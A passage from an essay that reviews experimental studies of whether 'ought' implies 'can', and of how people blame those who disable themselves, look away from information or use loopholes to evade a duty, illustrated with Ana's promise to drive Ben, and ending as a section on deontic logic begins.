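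In the second experiment, Adams is not at fault. He has promised to meet his boss on a train, but his car breaks down on the way to the station. The story is set before mobile phones existed. Participants rated whether he ought to keep the promise, whether he could, and whether he was to blame for not keeping it. Among those who accepted that he couldn't keep it, "ought" ratings correlated weakly with blame (0.24) and hardly at all with ability (0.07).

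The third experiment varied whether the agent was at fault for being unable to act, and whether he had promised to act or merely wanted to. Participants tended to say that he ought to do the impossible thing only when he had promised to do it and was at fault for being unable to, and even then only half said so. When he merely wanted to act, being at fault made no such difference, so participants were not simply using "ought" to criticise anyone who had been foolish.

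Chituc and colleagues conclude that judgements about what someone ought to do depend on whether the person is to blame, not on whether they can do it. Henne and colleagues use this to explain why philosophers find the principle that "ought" implies "can" so attractive. On their account, when we hear that a woman can't meet a friend because she has had a car accident, we assume that she didn't stage the accident to avoid the meeting. We then stop judging that she ought to go because she is blameless, but mistakenly think our reason is that she is unable to go.

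The evidence that ability makes no difference is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) reanalysed the data from the third experiment, using only participants who agreed that the agent couldn't act. "Ought" ratings correlated with blame (0.40) but also with ability (0.32). Kurthy and colleagues also object to the comparison with mere wishes, because a person who has decided to go to the cinema has no obligation of any kind to go. The comparison therefore doesn't show how people think about non-moral obligations.

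### Walter in hospital

Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, had already reached a broader conclusion. In eight experiments, they described people who, through no obvious fault of their own, were unable to act. In one story, Walter promises to pick up Brown from the airport but has a serious car accident that day. Participants chose the best of four statements, which combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". They also rated how strongly they agreed that the person deserved blame, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

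| Experiment | Participants | Why the agent can't act | Chose "obligated but not able" or similar | Average blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | Car accident / depression | 80% / 88% | 1.95 / 4.49 |
| 2, asked about "duty" | 160, with the next row | Paralysed legs / panic attack | 88% / 95% | 2.32 / 4.10 |
| 2, asked about "ought" | | Paralysed legs / panic attack | 98% / 89% | 2.18 / 4.11 |
| 3, story about "Walter" | 164, with the next row | Car accident / depression | 78% / 73% | 1.59 / 3.78 |
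| 3, story about "you" | | Car accident / depression | 91% / 88% | 2.43 / 4.23 |
| 4 | 41 | Lifeguard too far from a second swimmer | 93% | 1.83 |
| 5 | 81 | Legs paralysed suddenly / since birth | 88% / 95% | 2.05 / 1.38 |
| 6 | 81 | He can't swim fast enough / no human could | 90% / 95% | 2.20 / 1.78 |

In Experiment 7 (160 participants), a man named Michael sees a girl drowning but has just lost the use of his legs. When asked about moral obligation, 78% said he was obligated but unable to save her. When asked about legal obligation, 74% said he was neither obligated nor able. Participants therefore weren't calling everyone in trouble "obligated".

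Buckwalter and Turri conclude that ordinary people reject the principle. They hold that Walter still has a duty to go to the airport and fails to fulfill it, but has a complete excuse. On the traditional account, the accident cancels his duty, so he has done nothing that needs excusing.

People judged blame differently from obligation. In Buckwalter and Turri's Experiment 8, 79 people read about Walter's accident. One group chose between statements about obligation, and 85% said that he was obligated but unable. The other group chose between statements about blame, and 97% said that he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that people may accept a different principle, that blame implies "can", though they call the experiment only an initial test.

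The ratings for depression and panic attacks fit that suggestion, because participants often doubted that these conditions made a person unable to act. Everyone in Experiment 1 agreed that the accident made Walter literally unable to go to the airport, but only 32% agreed that his depression did. Participants also blamed him much more in the depression case. Buckwalter and Turri see this as a sign of the stigma attached to mental illness.

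Whether "blame implies 'can'" protects Ana depends on how it is worded. In *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, Cohen considers a version on which a person who is now to blame for not doing something must be able to do it now. But a lifeguard who carelessly let a child drown an hour ago is to blame now, even though he can't save the child now. On a more plausible version, a person is to blame only if she could have prevented the failure at some point. The lifeguard could have prevented the drowning, and Ana could have prevented her failure by keeping her car. This version resembles the role of capacity in the path model, and it doesn't protect people from blame when they make themselves unable to do their duty. Nobody in Buckwalter and Turri's stories does that on purpose, so we can't tell from their results which version people accept.

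### Changing the answers

Kurthy and colleagues suspected that participants were only summarising Walter's story. He makes a promise and then has an accident, and "obligated, but not able" describes these events in order. A participant could choose that answer while thinking that the duty ended with the crash.

To check this, they gave the story to 123 people and changed only the wording of the answers. The original answers joined obligation and inability with "but" or "and". In a second set, Walter was obligated "even if" he was unable, or not obligated "because" he was unable. A third set used the original joining words but put the inability first.

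| Wording | Participants | Obligated and unable | Not obligated and unable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 88% | 12% |
| "Even if" and "because" | 42 | 5% | 88% |
| Inability mentioned first | 40 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Reversing the order of two clauses nearly halved the number of people who said that Walter is obligated after the accident, though the order should hardly matter to someone who thinks so. In a second study, Kurthy and colleagues kept the original wording and added a follow-up question. Thirty-one people answered that Walter was obligated but unable, and also confirmed that he was literally unable to go. When asked whether they meant that he was still obligated after becoming unable, 23 of them said no.

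The researchers then ran four studies with a new procedure. They first made sure participants understood that the agent couldn't act, then told them there was no correct answer and asked for their personal opinion. Participants chose whether the agent was still obligated "under these circumstances", then rated blame from 1 (none) to 7 (full).

| Agent | Participants | Not obligated | Average blame |
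|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, in hospital after a car accident | 127 | 126 people | 1.47 |
| Playground worker, paralysed before he can remove broken glass | 86 | 86% | 1.79 |
| Lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers | 42 | 79% | 1.67 |
| Passer-by, paralysed while a girl drowns | 41 | 73% | 2.73 |

Whether the question about Walter used "obligated", "duty" or "ought" made no difference. The one person who thought he still had an obligation explained that he should send word and find somebody else to go, which is a different duty and one he might well be able to meet.

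Kurthy and colleagues used the playground story to test whether "because he is unable" steered people towards the second answer. When they removed the "because" and "even if" clauses, 84% still said that the worker was not obligated, compared with 88% with them. This is good evidence that those words didn't produce the result. The phrase "under these circumstances" could still have encouraged people to think about the moment of paralysis, but that is the moment the principle is about.

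The explanations also suggest why a minority said that the agent was still obligated. In the drowning story, about half of this minority seem to have mistaken the paralysis for fear, and said that the man should get over it. Those who said he was still obligated rated his blame at 4.91 on average, compared with 1.93 among the others. Some of the extra blame presumably came from people who thought he could have moved, but a few participants seemed to believe that he had a duty he couldn't fulfil.

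Both research teams found that people blame Walter little, but they disagree about whether he still has a duty. His average blame rating was 1.95 in Buckwalter and Turri's first experiment and 1.47 in the main study by Kurthy and colleagues, on slightly different seven-point scales. Buckwalter and Turri think people excuse Walter although his duty remains. Kurthy and colleagues think people blame him less because they no longer think he has a duty, and so don't see him as doing wrong.

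They concede that people may instead decide first that Walter isn't to blame and then deny that he had a duty, which would make the verdict seem more consistent. Psychologists call this "excuse validation".

### Describing and encouraging

In *How "Ought" Exceeds but Implies "Can"*, Turri proposes that each side is right about a different use of "ought". "You ought to do it" can describe a responsibility, which a person can have even if she is unable to fulfil it. It can also encourage her to act, which is pointless if she can't. Philosophers who find it obvious that "ought" implies "can" may be thinking of the encouraging use, while their opponents are thinking of the descriptive one.

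In Turri's first experiment, 120 people read about Alex, who has promised to deliver some documents by four o'clock. His sister Julia tells him he ought to deliver them by then. In one version she adds that this is barely possible, and in another that it is no longer possible. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that she was describing a moral obligation, and how much they agreed that she was encouraging him.

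| What the story conveys about Alex's chances | Describing | Encouraging |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.82 | 6.38 |
| He can just make it | 4.88 | 5.83 |
| He can no longer make it | 5.08 | 4.33 |

Alex's inability reduced the ratings for encouragement but not for description. Even the rating of 4.33 is slightly above the midpoint, perhaps because participants found it hard to see why else Julia would say such a thing.

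In a second experiment, 118 people drew bars on a timeline to show how long various statements remained true. When Alex had to set off by three to deliver a document by four, participants on average thought he could still do it until about 3:16 and that it was worth encouraging him until about 3:17. But they considered him responsible until about 4:09. When he could deliver the document by email up to the last minute, all three bars ended at around four.

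Turri regards this as a conclusive answer to the objection about timing, because participants marked the times themselves. The reply is strong but not conclusive. The statement was that Alex still had a responsibility "to deliver the document by 4pm", and some participants may have drawn the bar up to 4pm just because the statement mentioned that deadline. They may also have thought that Alex alone was to blame for not leaving by three. In that case the result would agree with what Chituc and colleagues found about people at fault, and we could learn little from it about Walter.

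Buckwalter and Turri's fifth experiment, which Turri also cites, provides a better objection to the timing explanation. Some participants read about a man whose legs had been paralysed since birth. There was no earlier time when he had a duty to rescue the drowning girl and could fulfil it, yet 95% still chose the answer that he ought to save her but was unable to. Kurthy and colleagues' suggestion about social roles might help explain this. They note that people may say a paralysed playground worker is obligated to remove glass because playground workers normally are. Perhaps participants likewise meant that anyone who sees a child drowning normally ought to help. This explanation is different from timing and needs its own test.

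In Turri's final experiment, which concerned blame, 202 participants each read one of several versions in which Julia said, either to Alex or about him, that he ought to deliver the package or ought to have delivered it. Participants took her to be describing a responsibility in every version. They clearly took her to be encouraging Alex only when she told him directly that he ought to deliver the package, and to be blaming him only when she told him directly that he ought to have delivered it.

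This suggests that if Ben says "You ought to drive me home" at six, he may be correctly describing what Ana owes him, but he can't sensibly say it to urge her to come. Both sides in the dispute could accept the complaint "You ought to have kept your car."

### Was Adams still obliged?

The studies by Kurthy and colleagues don't show what people think about agents like Ana, because nobody in them caused his own inability. Their main reply to the lunch experiment is that Adams behaves oddly by abandoning a friend without telling him, which may have led participants to misread the question. They accept that the principle may have an exception for people who make themselves unable to act.

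Hannon (2018), in *Intuitions, reflective judgments, and experimental philosophy*, tested the lunch story. Cohen reports that 70% of participants agreed that at 11:45 Adams, who had chosen to stay at home, still ought to meet Brown. Hannon then gave them three options: Adams was obligated to do what was now impossible, he ought to have met Brown because he should have left earlier, or neither statement captured their opinion. Of those who had agreed at first, 58% chose the second option.

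At most 42% of the 70%, or about 29% of all participants, therefore both agreed with the original statement and declined to reinterpret it as a remark about the past. That is far fewer than the answers to the original question suggest. But the choices Hannon offered may have caused some people who reject the principle to be missed. Someone could consistently believe both that Adams should have left earlier and that he still ought to be there, and might have preferred the statement about leaving earlier because it explained what he had done wrong.

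Cohen adds that participants may have wanted to blame Adams. If so, they would readily have agreed with any sentence implying that he had failed to do something he should have done, without paying much attention to the time it mentioned. Chituc and colleagues had rejected this sort of explanation because "ought" ratings didn't follow ability in their second experiment. Cohen replies that Adams was innocent in that story, so it can't show how people respond when they want to blame him. That seems right, but nobody has yet shown that a desire to blame produced the answers about lunch.

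The dispute remains open. In their review *Recent experimental work on "ought" implies "can"*, Semler and Henne (2019) still judged that there was evidence against the claim that "ought" conceptually entails "can". Most people do seem to think that Walter no longer has his duty when they are asked clearly about the time after his accident. It is less clear what they think about someone who stayed at home on purpose.

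### Do people blame self-disabling as much as refusal?

Whether Ana still has a duty at six doesn't determine how much people blame her. People who think the duty has lapsed can still blame her for lending the car, and people who think it continues can disagree about how serious it is to break it. The three separate claims to test are that people blame her more than if someone had stolen her car, that they blame her as much as if she had refused to drive, and that they blame her more than if she had refused.

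The evidence supports the comparison with a stolen car, though some of it is indirect. People blame agents like Walter very little. They were readier to say that Adams ought to meet Brown when he had chosen to stay at home, and in the other experiments by Chituc and colleagues, such "ought" ratings rose with ratings of blame. People would very probably blame Ana more for lending the car to escape the drive than for having it stolen. It is harder to say how much more, since a person can be sure that Adams ought to be at lunch without blaming him very much.

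None of these experiments directly tests whether people blame self-disabling as much as refusal, or more. In the stories that Henne and colleagues describe, every agent is unable to act by the time participants judge him. To make the comparison, researchers would also need a story about an agent who could still keep the promise but declined to.

Buckwalter and Turri did include an agent who was able to act in their seventh experiment. Among participants asked about moral obligation, Michael's average blame rating was 4.05 when he could swim to the drowning girl and 2.03 when sudden paralysis stopped him. But the paralysis was not his fault, so this compares someone who can act with someone who is innocently unable to. Participants also never read that the able Michael refused to help. The story stops once they learn that he can save the girl, and they then had to rate his blame for her drowning.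 That may be why they gave him only a middling score, even though letting her drown would have been dreadful.

The lunch story is also limited because Adams decided to break his promise before he became unable to keep it. At 11:30 he could still have met Brown, but he stayed at home because he no longer wanted to go, and by 11:45 he could not get there in time. Ana's case is different because she lends her car hours before Ben needs it, and at six she can tell him truthfully that she has no way to fetch him. If people blame Adams severely, they may be responding to an ordinary refusal to keep a promise rather than to his making himself unable to keep it.

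The path model suggests that, other things being equal, people would blame Ana about as much for lending out her car to get out of driving Ben as for refusing at six because she doesn't feel like driving. Either way, she leaves him stranded on purpose, and people will consider her reason, which is the same. They might blame her more for lending the car if they think that planning ahead shows greater determination, or that she is trying to pass off a choice as bad luck. They might blame her less if they accept her inability as a partial excuse, or if the loan helped her neighbour.

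A useful experiment would therefore keep those other things equal. Some participants would read that Ana's car was stolen, others that she lent it out to avoid the drive, and others that she kept it and refused to drive. In every version, Ben would learn at six that she wasn't coming and have the same wet walk home. Participants would rate how much blame Ana deserved for that walk. Researchers could also vary whether she told Ben why she had no car. If people blamed her more for lending the car than for refusing to drive, but only when she hid the reason, they would be objecting to the deception rather than to her making herself unable to drive.

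## How are people judged who look away or use a loophole?

Instead of lending out her car, Ana can get out of driving Ben home by leaving his message unread, or by reading it and driving him only half-way. Researchers know more about how people judge these two kinds of avoidance than about how they judge self-disabling, because experimenters have compared both kinds with open wrongdoing in the same experiment.

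### The wiggle-room game

In 2007 Dana, Weber and Kuang published a game in which players can avoid finding out how their choice affects someone else. They called the excuse this gives players "moral wiggle room". As Grossman and Hua describe the game in *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (2025), a player chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. Her choice also determines what a second person receives, in one of two equally likely ways.

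| Player's choice | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | She gets $6, the other person gets $1 | She gets $6, the other person gets $5 |
| B | She gets $5, the other person gets $5 | She gets $5, the other person gets $1 |

A player can click a button to see which column applies, or choose without looking. Players in a comparison group know from the start that the interests conflict. In the original experiment, 44% of players never clicked the button.

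*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in games of this kind, and 40% of the participants avoided the information. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vu says the analysis covered 22 research projects. When players knew that their interests conflicted, 55% gave up $1 so that the other person would get $5, compared with 39% when they had to click to find out.

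Some players who didn't click may have been distracted or confused. Vu argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because players who clicked were 7 percentage points more likely to share than players whom the experimenters told without a click. If people had failed to click only by accident, those who clicked would have been no more generous than anyone else. But this comparison doesn't show that the others wanted an excuse, because a thoroughly selfish player will take the $6 whatever she learns and so has no reason to click.

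The drop from 55% to 39% is better evidence. Out of 100 players, about 60 click, and about 62% of those share, which makes 37 people. If the experimenters had told all 100, 55 would have shared. So roughly 18 of the 40 who stayed ignorant would have shared if they had known, and the other 22 would have kept the larger sum anyway. These figures are approximate because they combine averages from different experiments, but they suggest that nearly half of the people who look away care enough about the other person to share if they know the facts, but would rather not know them.

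The proportion of people who look away varies widely with the set-up, ranging from 16% to 73% in the 14 published studies for which Grossman and Hua found figures. In one of Grossman's own experiments, it fell sharply when players had to say whether they wanted the information, instead of staying ignorant by default. Other researchers found no effect in Norwegian samples or in some experiments on donations. A few players seem to avoid the information so that they won't be tempted to act selfishly.

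The players had promised nothing, and it is debatable whether anyone has a duty to give up a dollar for a stranger. Ana's duty is clearer. If she guesses what Ben's message is about and leaves it unread because reading it would make her feel she had to go, she resembles the 18 players who would have shared if they had known.

### What observers infer

Some philosophers hold that people aren't to blame for what they do out of ignorance, however they came to be ignorant. Kirfel and her colleagues attribute this view to Ross, among others. On this view, we can blame Ana for not reading the message, but not for leaving Ben at the station.

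Most people don't seem to judge this way. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025), in *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, review the research and suggest that observers draw three kinds of conclusion from the fact that someone chose not to know:

- what she really knew or suspected, since people rarely avoid information that they expect to be harmless,
- what she would have done if she had known, since people have little use for information that wouldn't change their decision, and
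- what kind of person she is, and in particular how much she cares about others.

*Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing* (Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues, 2023) tested the first two in three experiments. In one story, Taylor runs a farming supplies company and must decide whether to sell a new fertiliser. A scientific study has shown that it kills wildlife. Taylor reads a report that either describes the finding, never mentions the study, or mentions the study without saying what it found. In the last case, Taylor either looks the study up or decides not to. Taylor always approves the fertiliser, and animals die.

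In the first experiment, 201 participants rated from 0 to 10 how responsible Taylor was for the harm and how likely Taylor had thought the harm was. In the second, 395 participants read a story that also included Taylor's belief about the chance of harm. An ignorant Taylor thought it was 20% in one version and 50% in another, while a knowing Taylor was certain that harm would occur. The averages below are approximations derived from the researchers' regression estimates.

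| Taylor's situation | Responsibility, experiment 1 | Expectation of harm, experiment 1 | Responsibility, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know, because the report never mentioned the study | 6.2 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Doesn't know, having decided not to look at the study | 7.9 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Knows, because the report gave the finding | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Knows, having looked the study up | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

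In the first experiment, participants rated Taylor about 1.7 points more responsible for choosing not to look than for not knowing. They also thought that a Taylor who looked away had expected harm more. When Taylor's beliefs were the same in both versions of the story, the gap in responsibility shrank to about 0.9 points, so the suspicion that Taylor expected harm probably explains only part of the effect.

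Participants in the second experiment also thought that a wilfully ignorant boss would have been more likely to launch the product even with full knowledge. In the third experiment, with 194 participants, the researchers therefore stated what the boss would have done. All the bosses were now ignorant and thought there was a 50% chance of harm. (The published estimate for the effect of wilfulness lies outside its own margin of error, presumably because of a misprint, so these averages use the middle of that margin.)

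| Why the boss doesn't know | Would have stopped the launch | Would have launched anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The report never mentioned the study | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| The boss decided not to look | 8.3 | 9.2 |

Looking away added nearly a whole point when the boss would have stopped the launch, but less than half a point when the boss would have gone ahead regardless. Part of the reason may be that ratings near 9 have little room to rise. But the first row also suggests that ignorance is a poor excuse when knowing the finding would not have changed the boss's decision. Participants assigned more responsibility to the boss who innocently missed the finding but would have ignored it than to the boss who looked away but would have acted on it.

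This bears on Noggle's distinction between a depraved attitude and a devious one. A depraved Ana would ignore Ben's message even if she had read it, while a devious Ana leaves it unread because she knows she would act on it if she read it. If people judge her as they judged these bosses, they will hold the depraved Ana more responsible. The comparison is imperfect because the story did not say that the boss avoided the study to be free to launch, and participants might have judged the boss more harshly if it had.

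The wiggle-room game also gives observers a reason not to assume that people who look away would have made the same choice with full knowledge. On the rough figures above, nearly half of those players would have chosen differently.

Some of the evidence for inferences about character comes from an earlier study by Kirfel and Hannikainen, which Kirfel and colleagues summarise in their review. Participants predicted how defendants would divide money with another person. They expected wilfully ignorant defendants to steal and unsuspecting ones to share fairly. They also saw wilfully ignorant defendants as more antisocial than unsuspecting ones, but less antisocial than defendants who had known what they were doing.

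### Is looking away as bad as knowing?

In these studies, the closest match to refusal is the boss who launches the fertiliser with full knowledge, like Ana reading the message and staying at home. In the first experiment, this boss scored about 9.4 for responsibility and the wilfully ignorant boss scored about 7.9, so looking away was a partial defence.

Staying ignorant also seems to protect people from punishment. In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) added a third person to a version of the wiggle-room game. This observer saw the player's choice and the resulting payments, and could then punish the player. When the result was unfair, observers punished players less if they had stayed ignorant than if they had looked first and then caused the same result. An ignorant player may have hoped that the other person would do well too, whereas a player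 who looked first knew that they would not.

Other evidence is less favourable to people who look away. *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* (Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz, 2024) uses stories about smaller wrongs. Rose, on her way to the dentist, parks in the only free space, which is reserved for disabled people at that hour. A man who needs the space misses his weekly therapy. In one version somebody has moved the sign, in another Rose sees a sign but doesn't stop to read it, and in a third she reads it and parks anyway.

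The 151 participants were much more willing to call Rose and people like her responsible when they had ignored a sign or a similar warning than when they had no chance to find out. But the researchers found no reliable difference between those who looked away and those who knew (p = .454, so a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance). This doesn't prove that people regard the two as equal, though Kovacevic and colleagues write as if it did. Kirfel and colleagues are also not quite right to list the study among those in which people judged wilful ignorance more leniently than knowledge.

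Kovacevic and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Kirfel and Hannikainen's because they asked about responsibility, while the earlier study asked about culpability. That explanation doesn't fit the fertiliser study, in which participants also rated responsibility but did distinguish a boss who looked away from one who knew. Differences between the stories may matter more than which question was asked. Rose could have read the sign in a second, and a driver who sees a sign beside an empty space can guess what it says. Participants may therefore have thought that she practically knew what it said.

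In a further study with about 450 participants, Kovacevic and colleagues varied whether the person wanted to find out. Participants rated people as less responsible if they had wanted to check but couldn't, and even less responsible if they had checked and received wrong information. The more a person seemed to care about finding out, the less responsible participants rated them (a correlation of −0.68).

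Participants were also less inclined to hold someone responsible for not finding out when finding out would have taken a lot of time and effort. This is reasonable, because someone who won't glance at a sign probably cares less about others than someone who won't spend an afternoon checking.

Surprisingly, the researchers found no reliable effect of how likely the person thought the harm was. Whether the ignorant Taylor put the chance of harm at 20% or 50% also made no reliable difference to how responsible people held Taylor. In terms of expected value, Ana has four times as much reason to read a message that is 80% likely to ask for a lift as one that is 20% likely to. People who judge her afterwards may hardly distinguish the two cases, although Kovacevic and colleagues think their stories may not have made the harm seem improbable enough.

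Reading the message would take Ana only a few seconds, so she can't say it was too much trouble. She is closer to Rose than to Taylor, who would have had to find and read a scientific paper. People would almost certainly hold Ana more responsible than if her phone had died. They might hold her a little less responsible than if she had read the message and stayed at home, but the difference may be very small because she already knows that Ben's train is due and guesses what he wants.

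### Do loopholes get people into less trouble?

Children start using loopholes early. For example, a father tells his daughter to put her tablet down, and she puts it down on the table and keeps playing. In *Loopholes*, Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 260 parents of 425 children, who reported that 60% of the children used loopholes or had in the past. Those who had since stopped typically started at five or six and used loopholes most often at seven or eight.

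The researchers then asked 55 adults to judge stories about children who obeyed a parent, disobeyed, or used a loophole. The adults expected a loophole to get the child into less trouble than disobedience (0.65 points less on a four-point scale) and to amuse the parent more. Twenty children aged four to ten also expected less trouble from a loophole, but a sample that small can only be a pilot.

Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, suspected that this leniency does not extend to moral violations. In their example, a man tells his unfaithful wife to stop seeing Bill. She does, but starts an affair with Ted. Most people would find this at least as outrageous as a plain refusal.

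In the first experiment, 360 American adults each read twelve stories about adults. Half read stories in neutral settings. For instance, Omar's housemate tells him not to bounce balls in the kitchen, and Omar bounces his basketball in the living room instead. The other half read stories in moral settings. In one, Finn takes a package from a neighbour's porch, his friend tells him to put that package back, and Finn puts it back and takes a different one. Each story also had versions in which the person simply obeyed or refused instead of using a loophole. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much trouble the person would get into with whoever had made the request, how upset the requester would be, and how funny the requester would find it.

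In a second experiment, 150 people saw the loophole and the refusal side by side and chose which would cause more trouble. The percentages in the last row come from the researchers' statistical model.

| Measure | Neutral settings | Moral settings |
|---|---|---|
| Extra trouble expected from refusing | 1.14 points | 0.25 points (p = .18) |
| Extra upset expected from refusing | 1.28 points | 0.30 points (p = .12) |
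| Choices that named the loophole as worse | about 15% | about 32% |

In neutral settings, participants clearly expected a loophole to have milder consequences than a refusal. In moral settings, the differences between loopholes and refusals were small enough to be due to chance, and participants no longer found loopholes funny. The change between the two settings was statistically reliable.

Parece and colleagues conclude that using a loophole in a moral setting is as bad as refusing. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that a moral setting narrows the gap between the two. In moral settings, participants still judged the loophole slightly less harshly in both comparisons, and when they had to choose which was worse, they chose refusal about two-thirds of the time. The researchers had thought that people might judge a loophole more harshly than a refusal in moral settings,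 and were surprised to find no sign of this. They suggest that refusal may already be about as bad as such behaviour can get.

Treating Finn as someone who avoids a moral duty is also a problem. He finds a way round his friend's request, but he owes it to his neighbour not to steal, and he breaks that duty as much by taking the second package as by keeping the first. The neighbour loses a parcel either way, whereas Omar leaves the kitchen, so his housemate gets part of what he wanted. The two settings may therefore differ in how much harm the loophole prevents as well as in whether morality is at stake. Parece and colleagues acknowledge that harm may be the explanation and that nobody has yet tested this.

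The ratings of trouble and upset are also predictions about how somebody else will react. A participant could expect Finn's friend to be furious but personally blame Finn only mildly, or the reverse. A later preprint with almost the same title, *Skirting the Sacred*, adds a third experiment, in which 453 participants judged blame, permissibility and offence. Moral settings again affected loopholes differently from refusals, so the earlier pattern did not only reflect predictions about what annoys friends and housemates. This result doesn't establish whether people blame a moral loophole as much as a refusal.

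When Ana drives Ben only half-way, she is evading a moral duty, like Finn, because she made a promise. But like Omar, she has given the other person part of what he wanted, since Ben now has only half as far to walk. People might blame her less than if she had stayed at home simply because his walk was shorter. To find out what they think of the loophole itself, researchers could change the story so that she drives him to a spot that is "away from the station" but just as far from his house.

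### The letter and the spirit of a rule

Someone who uses a loophole follows a rule's literal wording (its letter) but violates its purpose (its spirit). Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, asked people about traffic and parking laws where a driver can violate one without violating the other. Participants imagined being the driver and said whether they had violated the law's intention and whether they should get a ticket. The three studies below had 81, 61 and 60 participants.

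| What the driver did | What this broke | Violated the intention | Should get a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove at 57 mph where the limit was 55 | Letter only | 40.0% | 0% |
| Drove at 87 mph where the limit was 55 | Letter and spirit | 100% | 87.8% |
| Parked over a painted line, towards a wall | Letter only | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Parked over a painted line, into another space | Letter and spirit | 96.6% | 96.6% |
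| Was disabled, and used a disabled space in a friend's car without the right licence plate | Letter only | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| Was not disabled, and used a disabled space in a car with the right licence plate | Spirit only | 80.0% | 33.3% |

Garcia and colleagues argue that culpability depends mainly on whether someone violated the spirit of the law. The speeding and line-parking stories support this, since the driver broke the letter of the law in every version and participants were much more willing to punish him when he had also defeated its purpose. The results in the last two rows are harder to reconcile with this claim. Participants mostly agreed that a healthy driver in a disabled space had violated the law's purpose, but only a third thought he should get a ticket. More participants would have ticketed the disabled driver, who had done no harm to the people the law protects, though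 this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06).

The problem is probably that Garcia and colleagues use the ticket, a legal penalty, to measure culpability. Many people think officials shouldn't fine someone who has broken no written rule, but they could still despise the healthy driver.

In another study, Garcia and colleagues asked directly for ratings of culpability. Forty participants watched a news report about a homeowner in Georgia who had shot dead a 72-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease after the man wandered to the house and knocked on the door. A "stand-your-ground" law on self-defence may have covered the shooting. The more strongly participants thought the homeowner had violated the purpose of that law, the more culpable they judged him (a correlation of 0.60). But the correlation could also arise because people already angry with the homeowner decide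 that the law was never meant for people like him, much as Alicke's theory of blame would predict.

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) found that people across 15 field sites generally relied on a rule's letter more than its spirit when deciding whether an act violated the rule. But according to Parece and colleagues, who summarise this work, participants considered people morally blameworthy if they kept to the letter of a rule but violated its spirit, and not if they violated the letter but kept to the spirit.

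People may have good practical reasons to judge violations by a rule's literal wording. In one experiment in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, giving two players who could not communicate an incentive to agree on what a rule required made them stick more closely to its literal meaning. People who disagree about a rule's purpose can often still agree on what its words mean. This matters less between two friends. Ben and Ana both know why he wanted a lift, so neither needs to rely on the exact wording of his message.

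So people could easily say that Ana technically gave Ben "a lift from the station" and still blame her. Garcia and colleagues did not test how much they would blame her compared with someone who refused. They compared drivers who broke only the letter of the rule with drivers who broke both letter and spirit, or with drivers who broke only the spirit. To compare a loophole with open defiance, they would have needed to compare a healthy driver who had the right plate with a healthy driver who did not.

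### What about forestalling?

No published experiment seems to have asked people to judge someone who fulfils a duty, someone who refuses to fulfil it, and someone who keeps the same duty from arising, as Ana does if she switches off her phone. This gap is surprising, because forestalling a duty is fairly common. In *Sidestepping the rock and the hard place*, Lin, Schaumberg and Reich (2016) propose that some people try to avoid requests for help because they would lose money or some other resource if they agreed and reproach themselves if they refused. Lin and colleagues suggest that such people will avoid requests even in private and anonymous situations, where nobody else could think badly of them. Their theory is about why people forestall duties and does not address how others judge them for it.

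An experimenter could fill the gap by adapting the comparison between the stolen car, the lent car and the refusal. Ana's phone would be dead in one version and switched off in another, replacing the stolen and lent cars. In a third version she would refuse to drive Ben home, and in a fourth she would drive him. Participants would need to know why the phone was off, because otherwise they would probably assume the battery had died. A fifth version, in which Ana told Ben at noon that she was switching off her phone, would show how much of the blame was for leaving him waiting.

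The closest behaviour that researchers have studied to Ana switching off her phone is wilful ignorance, such as leaving a message unread to avoid an unwelcome request. If people judged the two alike, they would blame Ana more for switching off the phone than for letting it die, and perhaps slightly less than for refusing. But someone who leaves a message unread has still been asked, while Ana can truthfully say that Ben never asked her. Some people may accept that as a valid defence, while others may think she wronged Ben by making sure he couldn't ask.

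## How can a formal logic say what an agent with obligations should do?

Even without an experiment on how people judge Ana for switching off her phone, we can check whether she has broken a duty by writing the duty down exactly and working out what follows from it. Logicians do this in deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) also lists subtler notions among its subjects, such as acts beyond the call of duty and the least one can do.)

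The basic symbol is O, for "obligatory". O(drive) means that Ana ought to drive Ben home. An act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. In Standard Deontic Logic, the best-known system, O(drive) is true if Ana drives Ben in every ideal world. An ideal world is a possible course of events in which everything is as it ought to be. By assumption, there is always at least one. Ana can't both drive Ben and not drive him in the same world, so she can never have both a duty to drive him and a duty not to.

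It also follows that whatever an obligatory act implies is obligatory too. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, want to keep some form of this principle, because someone who must not kill should be able to infer that he must not kill by strangling. But the principle has the odd result that if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it, since posting it makes "post or burn" true. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, avoid this by allowing only simple contents inside O, so their logic cannot express a duty to "post or burn".

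To guide action, a logic also has to combine rules with facts. For example, we would expect to conclude that Ana must drive Ben from the rule that she must drive him if he asks and the fact that he has asked. Logicians call this step factual detachment. Whether we can take it depends on how we write the rule.

### Two ways to write Ana's promise

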